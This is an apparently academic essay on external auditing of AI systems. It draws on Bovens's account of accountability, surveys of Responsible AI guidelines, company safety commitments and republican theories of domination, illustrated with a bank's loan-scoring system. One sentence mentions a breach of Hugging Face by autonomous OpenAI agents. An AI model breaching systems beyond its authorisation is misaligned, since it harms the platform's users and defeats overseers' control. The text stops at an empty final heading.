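# Accountability for AI Systems: External Auditing as a Check on Developers' Power over Affected People

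## The parties to an AI system and the kinds of audit

An AI audit is an examination of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Audits have become a common proposal for governing AI because banks, employers and public agencies now rely on these systems when deciding who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and applicants can seldom question how the decision was made. Political philosophers in the republican tradition use the word "domination" for power that the people under it cannot check. Their usual remedy is accountability, which obliges the powerful to explain themselves to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. An external audit, conducted by someone outside the organisation, is one possible way to provide that accountability.

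### One loan and three parties

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning system to score applications for personal loans. The developers are all those who shape the system before the bank uses it: the managers who decide that it should exist, the programmers who build it and the lending experts who advise them. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The affected people are primarily the applicants, but also anyone else the system's decisions concern or affect, such as a spouse whose income appears on the form.

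The developer and deployer can be the same organisation, if the bank builds the system in-house, but they are often separate. More companies may also be involved, since a software vendor can build its product on a model it rents from a larger AI company. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) observe in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that a firm which assembles such a product may have to answer for the product's failures despite having little control over the underlying technology.

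Developers and the bank settle much of the outcome before anyone applies. Developers choose the training data, the past loans from which the system learns. They decide how many years to go back, which facts about each borrower to include, and what counts as a bad loan (one missed payment, three, or a default). If the bank used to lend mainly to salaried people with long credit histories, the records will hold little about anyone else. The system can lose the bank money by approving someone who won't repay, or deny a loan to someone who would have repaid. Developers decide how much of each kind of error to accept when they tune the system, and the bank decides again when it sets the cut-off, the score below which it refuses. A higher cut-off means fewer unpaid loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid. No calculation can show where the cut-off belongs, because that depends on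 how much weight the bank gives to the applicant's loss.

The applicant sees the application form and the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles her to the reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied that duty to AI in two circulars. The CFPB (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and the CFPB (2023) added that they could not simply tick items on a sample form if those items did not match the real reasons. But the regulation's official interpretation, as the CFPB noted in guidance on AI lending, does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. She may therefore learn that the problem was her length of employment, but not how many more months would have been enough, whether the bank accepted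 others with the same record, or how often the system is wrong about people like her.

### How the system learns, and why its scores are hard to explain

Programmers build a machine-learning system from past cases instead of writing its rules one by one. For a lending system, they start with past loans, each recorded as a row of facts (income, debts, years in the job, postal code) and an outcome, repaid or not. They run a procedure that starts with more or less arbitrary weights on the facts, predicts the outcome of every past loan, compares the predictions with the actual outcomes, and shifts the weights a little to reduce the errors. The computer repeats the last three steps many times. The result is a formula that turns the facts on a new application into a score.

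That formula reproduces whatever patterns the records contain. If few past borrowers from a certain postal code repaid, the system will give lower scores to everyone who applies from there, including those who would have repaid. Removing the postal code from the data may change little if other facts, such as the applicant's employer, carry the same information. The mistake is also hard to notice from inside the bank. The bank learns of a bad approval when the loan goes unpaid, but it gets no such evidence of a wrongful refusal, because the applicant never got the loan that would have proved the score wrong. When the bank retrains the system on its own recent lending, nothing in the new records corrects the error.

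Explaining a single score is also difficult. Anyone can read a simple scorecard with ten factors and a fixed number of points for each. Larger models combine hundreds of inputs using thousands or millions of learned numbers, and the effect of one input depends on the values of many others. Someone could print out every number in the model and still not have a reason that an applicant could dispute. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat this opacity as a serious obstacle to auditing, but argue that outsiders can still assess a system against standards using documentation, activity logs and traceable data, even if the system is not inherently explainable. An examiner who cannot say why the bank refused one applicant may still be able to find out how refusal rates differ between groups of applicants.

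AI systems are opaque partly for commercial reasons, which better techniques for explaining models will not remove. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), firms may withhold information even from their own assessors because they are concerned about confidentiality or put commercial delivery first.

Responsible AI guidelines are one response to these worries. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many such sets of principles for how organisations ought to build and use AI. An expert group of the European Commission published one set in 2019 that laid the groundwork for the EU's AI Act. Verma and colleagues list its seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Such guidelines are not law, and a bank can endorse all seven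 requirements without any applicant being able to tell whether it acts on them. Finding out requires an audit, which compares the bank's conduct with a stated requirement.

### What an audit is and who carries it out

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, has a general definition of an audit that also fits AI systems. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. If one criterion is the bank's policy that a loan officer reviews every refusal, an auditor can draw a sample of refusals and look for the officer's review in the files. Before an auditor can use "the system should be fair" as a criterion, someone has to turn it into a requirement that evidence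 can show is met or not met. Whoever writes that requirement decides much of what the audit can find.

Writers on AI usually classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the audited organisation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) describes first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors the company hires, and third-party audits by people who have no contract with it. Amazon's best-known internal review, a first-party audit, found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and the company dropped the algorithm. Internal auditors tend to have the best access to a system, but companies seldom publish the findings, and the Amazon case is an exception.

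One second-party audit led to a dispute over the word "audit". Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, engaged the researchers Wilson and Mislove to examine its code and test the system on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the published study as a "third-party audit". Many members of the research community where the study appeared objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the work and that several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired the audit firm ORCAA. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

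The usual example of a third-party audit is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of a risk score used in the US justice system. In 2016, its journalists showed that the score falsely marked Black defendants more often than white defendants as likely to reoffend.

ISO uses the same labels differently. Its second-party audits are those by a customer or another interested party, so the bank's inspection of its own software vendor would qualify, and its third-party class includes certification bodies and regulators. The main difference between the two vocabularies concerns who pays the auditor. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), writing from the audit firm BABL AI in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, count auditors as independent if they have no contract with the company, or if the company pays them under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.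 Their model is financial auditing, where the company under audit normally pays. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) would class an accounting firm paid by the company it audits as a second-party auditor. They warn that such a firm may cater to its client, which can lead to audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable.

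An external auditor may still depend on the company it audits. A consultancy paid by a bank and a newspaper with no ties to the bank are both external, so an applicant the bank refused has good reason to ask which of them examined the system.

### Assessments, evaluations, certificates and investigations

Several other activities are easy to confuse with an audit. Applied to the bank's loan system, they look like this:

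| Activity | Typical question | Who usually does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom might the system harm, and how? | The developer or the bank, often before launch | A list of risks in order of priority |
| Model evaluation | How well does the model predict repayment? | Anyone with suitable test data | Measurements |
| Audit | Does the system, or the bank, meet a stated requirement? | Internal or external auditors | A finding on that requirement |
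| Certification | Does the system deserve a mark of conformity? | A certification body | A certificate |
| Investigation | Is the system treating people wrongly? | Journalists or academics, often without the bank's help | A published report |

Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from impact assessments by their results. An audit ends in a determination that others can act on, such as a pass or a fail, while an assessment is open-ended. Hartmann and colleagues, however, survey both under one heading. They say the boundary is hard to draw because a study of one harm can form part of a broad assessment of a system's effects on a population.

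Evaluation is a wider term than audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them, and uses "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. In the paper's usage, an audit draws on such work to assure others that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. In the loan case, a test may show that the scoring model predicts repayment well, but it cannot show whether loan officers override the scores or whether the bank is still running the tested version. The paper calls judging a whole organisation from one component an "abstraction error".

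A certificate is a statement issued after an examination, and its worth depends on who did the examining. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company may market a high-risk system. Verma and colleagues explain that in some cases a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, performs the assessment. In others, the company assesses itself. Through accreditation, a national body confirms that the certifiers and testers are themselves competent and impartial. Certificates can also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them.

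Researchers disagree about whether investigations by outsiders count as audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call them third-party audits. Lam and colleagues do not, arguing that the investigators lack proper access to the system, and they point out that journalists themselves usually speak of "analyses" or "investigations". The history of the term gives some support to the broader usage. Hartmann and colleagues note that government economists developed the original "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing, and that social scientists later adopted them as field experiments. These studies tested how people behaved rather than examining financial accounts.

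The two camps want "audit" to mean different things. People who need assurance want an auditor with enough access to vouch for a system, which an outsider can rarely do. Exposing wrongdoing requires only evidence of one serious fault, and ProPublica's work suggests that outsiders can sometimes get it without the company's cooperation.

### A word without a settled meaning

In 2022 Costanza-Chock and colleagues published what they described as the first comprehensive scan of the field. They identified 438 people in 189 organisations whose work was relevant to AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures and collected 152 survey responses. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told them that auditing was "sort of an aspirational category". The survey results support her description. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit themselves. Just 7 per cent of practitioners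 said they followed a standardised framework and set of tools, and most used methods they had devised themselves. More than three quarters of the auditors examined accuracy and statistical fairness, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision, which would matter most to our refused applicant.

Outsiders could rarely check the auditors' work. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several respondents cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation then failed to make.

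People in the field also disagreed about whether the law should define an audit. About 47 per cent of survey respondents wanted regulation to define it explicitly, and 53 per cent preferred standards and guidelines without a specific definition. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that disingenuous businesses would rush in if governments required "audits" without defining them. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA feared that the law would define audits too narrowly. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, mostly American, and left out most community-led auditing, but the interviews produced similar findings on standards.

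Later work shows more activity but not much more agreement. The UK government counted over 524 companies in the country's market for AI "assurance", the broader business of measuring and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust. It considers auditing one of the more mature parts of that market, but says the quality of the market's goods and services is still unclear. Davis and colleagues reviewed research literature up to late 2024 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", under 5 per cent refer to an established standard, and about two thirds propose a method without applying an existing one. Most have no independent external auditor. Davis and colleagues compare these exercises with audits in aviation, where trained external auditors work to a common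 standard, and conclude that the AI exercises resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

Definitions of an AI audit still differed in 2026. For companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Auditing* requires third parties to verify the companies' claims and evaluate their practices, with deep access to non-public information. *Impact Matters!* (2026) uses a much looser definition, which counts any independent assessment of a target against stated expectations as an audit if it aims at accountability. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for tests of the technology and prefers "assurance" for the whole process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A company that announces an independent audit may therefore have undergone months of inspection with full access, or only a contractor's check of a few figures.

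Demand for outside examination has grown all the same. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) traces recent calls for independent oversight to events such as the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by autonomous OpenAI agents, and to a wave of lawsuits over harm from chatbots. Some bills in the United States would require audits of frontier AI developers, but the companies are reluctant to give auditors access to their models. An auditor who depends on the company's permission is somewhat like the loan applicant, who sees only what the bank chooses to show her or the law makes it disclose. This dependence makes it uncertain whether an outside examination can check the power of those who build and deploy these systems.

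## What accountability means and what Responsible AI guidelines ask for

When an auditor finds that a bank's scoring system wrongly refuses loans, whether the bank has to answer for it depends on who can demand an explanation and what they can do if the explanation is poor. Scholars of public administration call such relations accountability and study them mostly in government. Most Responsible AI guidelines also include a commitment to accountability, so the scholars' definition is a way to test how much the guidelines require.

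### The elements of accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England ordered property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and his agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The ruler was holding his subjects to account, whereas citizens now expect to hold those who govern them to account. Mark Bovens recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and complains that the modern term resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

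The actor can be a person or an organisation. In the loan case it might be the bank, the vendor that built the scoring system, or a manager at either. Outsiders often struggle to work out who contributed what, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways to deal with this. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own part. He thinks the last is the fairest, but courts and regulators often pursue the organisation because they then don't have to establish which official did what.

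The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional body or a journalist. Different forums apply different standards. A court would ask whether the bank's refusals broke the law, while a banking supervisor might care more about unpaid loans. Bovens is less sure that interest groups and clients count as forums, because they often cannot pass judgment or impose anything on the actor, and a refused loan applicant is in much the same position.

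The duty to explain can come from the law, from custom or from the actor itself, and Bovens gives a voluntary audit as an example of a self-imposed duty. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to give an account, and that it give this account to a particular forum instead of publishing whatever it likes. Voluntary audits don't fit these requirements well. A bank that commissions one this year may feel bound to answer the auditor's questions, but it is free to stop the audits next year.

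Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Some require only that the actor reports and the forum debates and judges. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it also covers rewards, damage to a reputation, and the work of ombudsmen, who often secure redress without formal power to punish.

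The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. An AI auditor with no power to punish can therefore still be part of an accountability relation if someone with power acts on the findings. Auditors reported unheeded recommendations to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which suggests that often no one with power does.

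In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue. People who praise an official as "accountable" usually mean that she is open, fair and responsive, but they disagree about what those qualities demand, and the standards vary with the role and the period. It is easier to establish whether a mechanism exists, because one can look for the forum and find out what it can do. Politicians often use the word only for its pleasant associations. Bovens cites Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills proposed in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term with "accountability" in the title, most of which hardly used the word again. An organisation can also have the virtue without the mechanism. A conscientious bank may check every refusal twice and still give an applicant who thinks both checks were wrong nobody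 to complain to.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and explainability

Writers on AI often use these four terms as synonyms for accountability. Some variations on the loan case show that each can be present without it.

Responsibility concerns who brought something about and who deserves praise or blame for it. Suppose a programmer at the vendor leaves out the records of self-employed borrowers to save time. She is responsible for the wrongful refusals that follow, and may know it, but she is not accountable if nobody can ask her about it. (Some philosophers argue that AI also creates a "responsibility gap", where a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.)

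Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. The bank might pay a group of refused applicants to settle their claims, admit nothing, and require them to stay silent. It would then have met a liability, and even faced a consequence, without explaining its conduct to anyone.

Transparency means that information is available. If the bank published its code and refusal rates on its website, it would be unusually transparent, but it still wouldn't have to answer questions about them. Bovens regards open information as an important precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, because information can be open without any particular forum scrutinizing it.

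Explainability is a property of the system. If a bank uses a simple scorecard, an applicant could work out that she lost twelve points for having changed jobs recently. But the bank does not have to justify the deduction to her, and she cannot make it reconsider.

A more explainable system would not prevent every failure of accountability either. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives the example of a personnel officer who uses software to rate job applications. Her managers press her to use it for every post and give her little time or training, so she doesn't know that it is unsuitable for some posts. She can report her reasons truthfully and still not give a satisfactory answer. A rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation from her, but not from her managers or the company that designed the software.

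### What surveys of the guidelines found

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents with principles or guidelines for ethical AI and sorted their contents into eleven themes. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Transparency was the most common theme, appearing in 73 documents. Responsibility appeared in 60, but that category also includes accountability, liability and "acting with integrity", so the number that mention accountability itself may well be lower.

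The documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Some assigned them to developers and others to designers, "institutions" or "industry", and they differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. The forum was also unclear, since Jobin and colleagues could not establish from the documents who should enforce ethical oversight. They also found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations made most of the proposals to use audits for transparency, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions.

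Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used a smaller sample and a stricter rule for counting topics. He searched academic databases and Google, followed up references, and checked the results against AlgorithmWatch's crowdsourced *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. He excluded texts that were more than five years old, not in English or of purely national interest, which left 22. These included the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the EU expert group's guidelines and short lists from companies such as Google and Microsoft. He counted a topic only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in the very shortest texts.

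By that stricter test, accountability appeared in 17 of the 22 documents. Human oversight, control or auditing, which Hagendorff counted as one topic, appeared in 12, and certification of AI products in four. Only two documents explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. Hagendorff observes that the most popular topics, including accountability, are those for which engineers have found or could find technical fixes. Software can help, for example by logging how a system reached each decision, but the log is useful only to a forum that already has the right to see it.

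Later reviews covered more documents. One for the Council of Europe (2020) examined 116 and found no principle common to all of them. The documents tended to share generic principles but differed sharply on what anyone should do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200. The reviews' samples overlap, so their findings are not independent. A high count for accountability also shows only that authors thought it worth including.

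### Testing public-sector guidelines against the definition

Loi and Spielkamp looked more closely at what guidelines mean by accountability. They chose 16 documents with a direct connection to the public sector from the 172 then in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. These came from bodies such as the Council of Europe and the governments of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Only one researcher coded the texts, so no second reader could catch a misreading. The table compares the demands they found with Bovens's elements.

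| Element | What the 16 guidelines ask for, taken together |
|---|---|
| Actor | Identifiable people in charge, and a chain of responsibility through design and use |
| Duty to explain and justify | Records of processes and outcomes, reasons for design choices, explanations of individual decisions |
| Forum | Varies: the individuals affected, the general public or independent experts |
| Questions | A chance for people to contest automated decisions, but little on what auditors may ask |
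| Judgment | Evaluations, impact assessments and expert reviews, largely as part of the organisation's own controls |
| Consequences | Remedies or compensation in some documents; sanctions are less clear |

The guidelines are most specific about the actor and the records it should keep. They give less detail on who may demand an answer and what happens when the answer is bad. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that many of the measures listed under "accountability" are ordinary safety and quality controls. These are worth adopting, but they count as accountability only if someone outside the agency is entitled to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and someone can impose a sanction.

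Loi and Spielkamp describe two ways to meet that condition. In direct public accountability, the agency discloses information to the public, which questions and judges it. In indirect public accountability, the agency opens itself to auditors who are legally entitled to truthful answers. In this case, the public acts through its legislators and courts, which can punish both the agency and the auditor. Financial auditing already works like this, although they remark in a footnote that such systems "often fail, sometimes spectacularly".

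Disclosure to the public has obvious weaknesses. The press notices only a few cases, and most people cannot assess a complex system or choose a different public authority. Auditors could partly make up for this. But Loi and Spielkamp do not think that the case for public accountability rests entirely on better results. They imagine a software company's chief executive whose ethical and economic principles are sounder than those of the government she supplies. She builds her own principles into the product instead of those the government asked for, and the community is better off. They call this a benign technocracy, because citizens no longer govern themselves through officials who answer to them. The example will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, but it explains why a developer might still need to be accountable even when it behaves well.

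Accountability is harder to establish when a company hires an auditor voluntarily, because the auditor's right to ask questions comes from a contract and the only sanction is that consumers may stop trusting the company. Loi and Spielkamp accept this as accountability if the company's reputation actually depends on how well it controls its systems. That condition looks doubtful for a bank's loan applicants, because the bank needs the good opinion of its customers and investors, and the applicants it rejects may not belong to either group.

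### The charge of ethics washing

"Ethics washing" is the accusation that companies adopt ethical principles to look responsible and keep legislators away, while carrying on as before. Hagendorff makes a version of this accusation, arguing that when companies write their own guidelines, they suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and so continually discourage binding law. The guidelines can also calm public critics without any change in the practice they criticised. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and IBM, can point to it whenever someone proposes regulation.

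Hagendorff gives little direct evidence of what the companies intended, and motives probably vary. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) sets out a typology of the reasons organisations publish such documents. For the people affected, though, the motive matters less than the lack of a forum. A bank's sincere belief in its principles gives a refused applicant no greater right to an answer.

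Some evidence suggests that a written code of ethics does little by itself. Hagendorff (2019, preprint) describes an experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with ethical dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data, code quality and honesty towards customers. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other participants' answers on any of the dilemmas.

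Hagendorff concludes from this that such codes have almost no effect, but the experiment can't establish that much. The participants answered hypothetical questions, and a sample of 168 could easily miss a small effect. The experiment is good evidence that a code has little effect on its own. But none of the participants had to defend an answer to a professional body, so the experiment provides little evidence about codes that somebody enforces.

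Pressure from people can work where written guidelines do not. Hagendorff notes that Google withdrew from Maven, a US military AI project, after its employees protested, though he suspects that fear for the company's reputation also played a part. Google's staff acted as an informal forum, and they had leverage that loan applicants seldom have.

### Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

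In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders probe their models for dangers, to protect model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model) and to report publicly on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

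The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3, and no company met every indicator. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent in one place, but the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.) Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34.4 per cent for measures such as offering rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

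Wang and colleagues scored companies on public evidence, so 53 per cent is not the share of promises kept. A company got a zero where they found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company might guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

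The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed any company's conduct. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments or report publicly on how companies carried them out. Wang and colleagues could therefore read what the companies chose to publish, but they had no right to ask for more, and a poor score carried no penalty beyond embarrassment.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies committed to publishing a safety framework, a document stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. This commitment is a clearer test because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not, including all three Chinese signatories.

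### From voluntary norms to law

Defenders of soft norms reply that guidelines should also be judged by the laws that grow out of them. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines laid the groundwork for the AI Act, and companies' safety frameworks have since led to legal requirements too. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts similar obligations on its signatories. According to the article, there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead at first, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. Legislators then had a ready vocabulary and a set of practices the industry was already used to.

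This reply is a strong objection to the claim that guidelines only delay regulation. A statute can add the obligation and the consequences that a voluntary text lacks. But if a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company's obligations are only as demanding as that framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A regulator or auditor who has to enforce such a framework will have the same difficulty.

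The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance dates in the United States and the EU approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, clear authority over decisions or genuinely independent audits.

The companies also control the wording of their voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the commitments of frontier AI developers as "failing" on four of six dimensions of governance. It notes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, competition gives the others a reason to do the same. Unless the law also restricts such revisions, a company that no longer wants to keep a promise can change its framework instead of breaking the promise.

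## Domination: power that those under it cannot check

Republican philosophers argue that when a company can rewrite its own safety commitments, the people who depend on them have a complaint even if the company never weakens them, because those people are safe only as long as the company wishes them to be. "Republican" here refers to a line of thought that runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the American founders, not to the American party. The Romans used *dominatio* for a master's power over a slave, and contrasted the slave with the *liber*, a free person who needed nobody's permission to act.

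Philip Pettit revived this idea of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) and developed it in *On the People's Terms* (2012). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* quotes his definition that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an earlier version, in which the dominator can interfere "with impunity and at will". The word "impunity" connects domination with accountability, since an actor that must answer to a forum and may face consequences cannot interfere with impunity.

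### Why unused power can make people unfree

Suppose a slaveholder has the legal right to whip his slaves but leaves them alone. Republican political theorists consider these slaves unfree because they can do as they like only while their master permits it. The liberal view that Isaiah Berlin made famous equates freedom with the absence of interference. Republicans find two of its implications absurd: that these slaves are largely free, and that a slave becomes freer by learning to read his master's moods and so avoid punishment.

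The same reasoning applies to a benevolent dictator who governs wisely and seldom interferes. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) imagines a dictator who also explains when and why he will interfere. His subjects are better informed, but they still cannot stop him. Joseph Priestley similarly complained in 1769 that, although Britain governed its American colonies lightly, a parliament that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

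Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time. He says she has latitude but not liberty. A loan applicant may be in a similar position before any bank has refused her. If she hears that a short time in a job lowers her score, she may stay in a job she wants to leave.

Some power of this kind matters little, such as the power of whoever reaches a café first to take the last seat. Pettit objects most strongly to power over the "basic liberties", the choices that people need to live well in their society. His examples include speaking, moving house, making contracts and getting access to material resources.

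### Interference, influence, inequality and harm

For Pettit, interference means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for instance) or misrepresenting it. The slave of the kindly master suffers domination without interference. Interference can also occur without domination. Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When she asks for a drink without giving notice and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms, so he does not dominate her.

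The loan case fits this definition less neatly. A bank that refuses to lend withholds a benefit, which is not obviously the same as removing an option the applicant had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Tom O'Shea raises this difficulty about medical care, where patients may depend on people who can decline to help them. A republican can answer that access to contracts and resources is a basic liberty. But then someone has to decide what applicants may expect of a lender before a refusal can count as interference. The difficulty is smaller when a lender calls in an existing loan or an agency stops a benefit that someone already receives.

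Influence need not involve domination either. An advertisement may persuade our applicant to borrow, but she can ignore it. It becomes interference if it misleads her about the terms.

Inequality is also distinct from domination. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts that some people may travel by private plane while others cannot, provided that the rich don't gain control over anyone else's basic liberties. His rough guide is the "eyeball test", by which people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

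Niko Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about standing beneath another person in a hierarchy, which he calls subordination. Pettit objects that, on this view, Nora's problem in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* would disappear if her husband, Torvald, were entirely well-meaning and regretted the power the law gave him. Kolodny also holds that only individuals can subordinate individuals. On his view, an applicant's complaint would therefore have to be against the bank's managers, whereas on Pettit's it can be against the bank itself.

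Philosophers disagree about whether domination requires unequal power. Andreas Schmidt argues that two equally fast gunslingers dominate each other, and Frank Lovett, a leading theorist of domination, has come to agree. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, replies that this view would make domination quite a different concept. The dispute does not affect the case of a loan applicant, because a bank has far more power than she does.

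Domination also differs from harm. A bank that wrongly refuses an applicant harms her even if she later gets the decision reversed, and a bank that has never made a mistake may still dominate her if nobody could correct one. Some critics think this separates domination too far from what people suffer. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat any of the smaller children but only ever beats the Black ones. Pettit's definition implies that the bully dominates the white children as well. Republicans can reply that the Black children suffer violence in addition to domination, but they then concede that domination does not fully measure how badly the powerful treat people. Similarly, if a lender made more errors about one group, that would be a further wrong, and counting the people under the lender's power would not reveal it.

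### Three dimensions of domination in a loan application

Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) defines domination as dependence on a relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power. The degree of domination varies with how dependent the weaker party is, how far the other's power over her reaches, and how arbitrary that power is. If any of these is close to zero, so is the domination. Suppose our applicant wants to buy a van and work for herself.

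| Dimension | Only one bank will consider her | Several independent banks | Several banks that all rely on one vendor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence: what it costs her to go elsewhere | High, because there is no other lender | Low, because she can apply next door | High, because the same score follows her |
| Reach of power: how far the lender can affect her choices | Wide, because a refusal ends her plan | Narrow, because a refusal costs her an afternoon | Wide, though the vendor holds much of the power |
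| Arbitrariness: how free the lender is from effective constraints | Considerable, because the law forbids some grounds and requires reasons, but the bank sets the cut-off | The same for each bank | Greater, because she has no dealings with the vendor |

Competition between banks reduces their domination of the applicant without any new rule or any improvement in their motives. It changes the first two dimensions together, which supports Pamela Pansardi's criticism. She suggests that dependence and power may not be separate conditions, because one party's power over another comes from controlling what the other cannot get elsewhere. The third column shows why counting lenders can mislead. If the lenders share a vendor, the applicant can switch banks and still be assessed by the system that refused her.

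Pettit is more doubtful about measuring domination. He lists five ways it can vary in a single choice, including whether the power is lasting or momentary and how much trouble using it would cause the holder. Adding these up across all of a person's choices would be very difficult, so he prefers to ask whether she has the protected status of a free person, which the eyeball test is meant to determine.

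### Binding rules or control by the people affected

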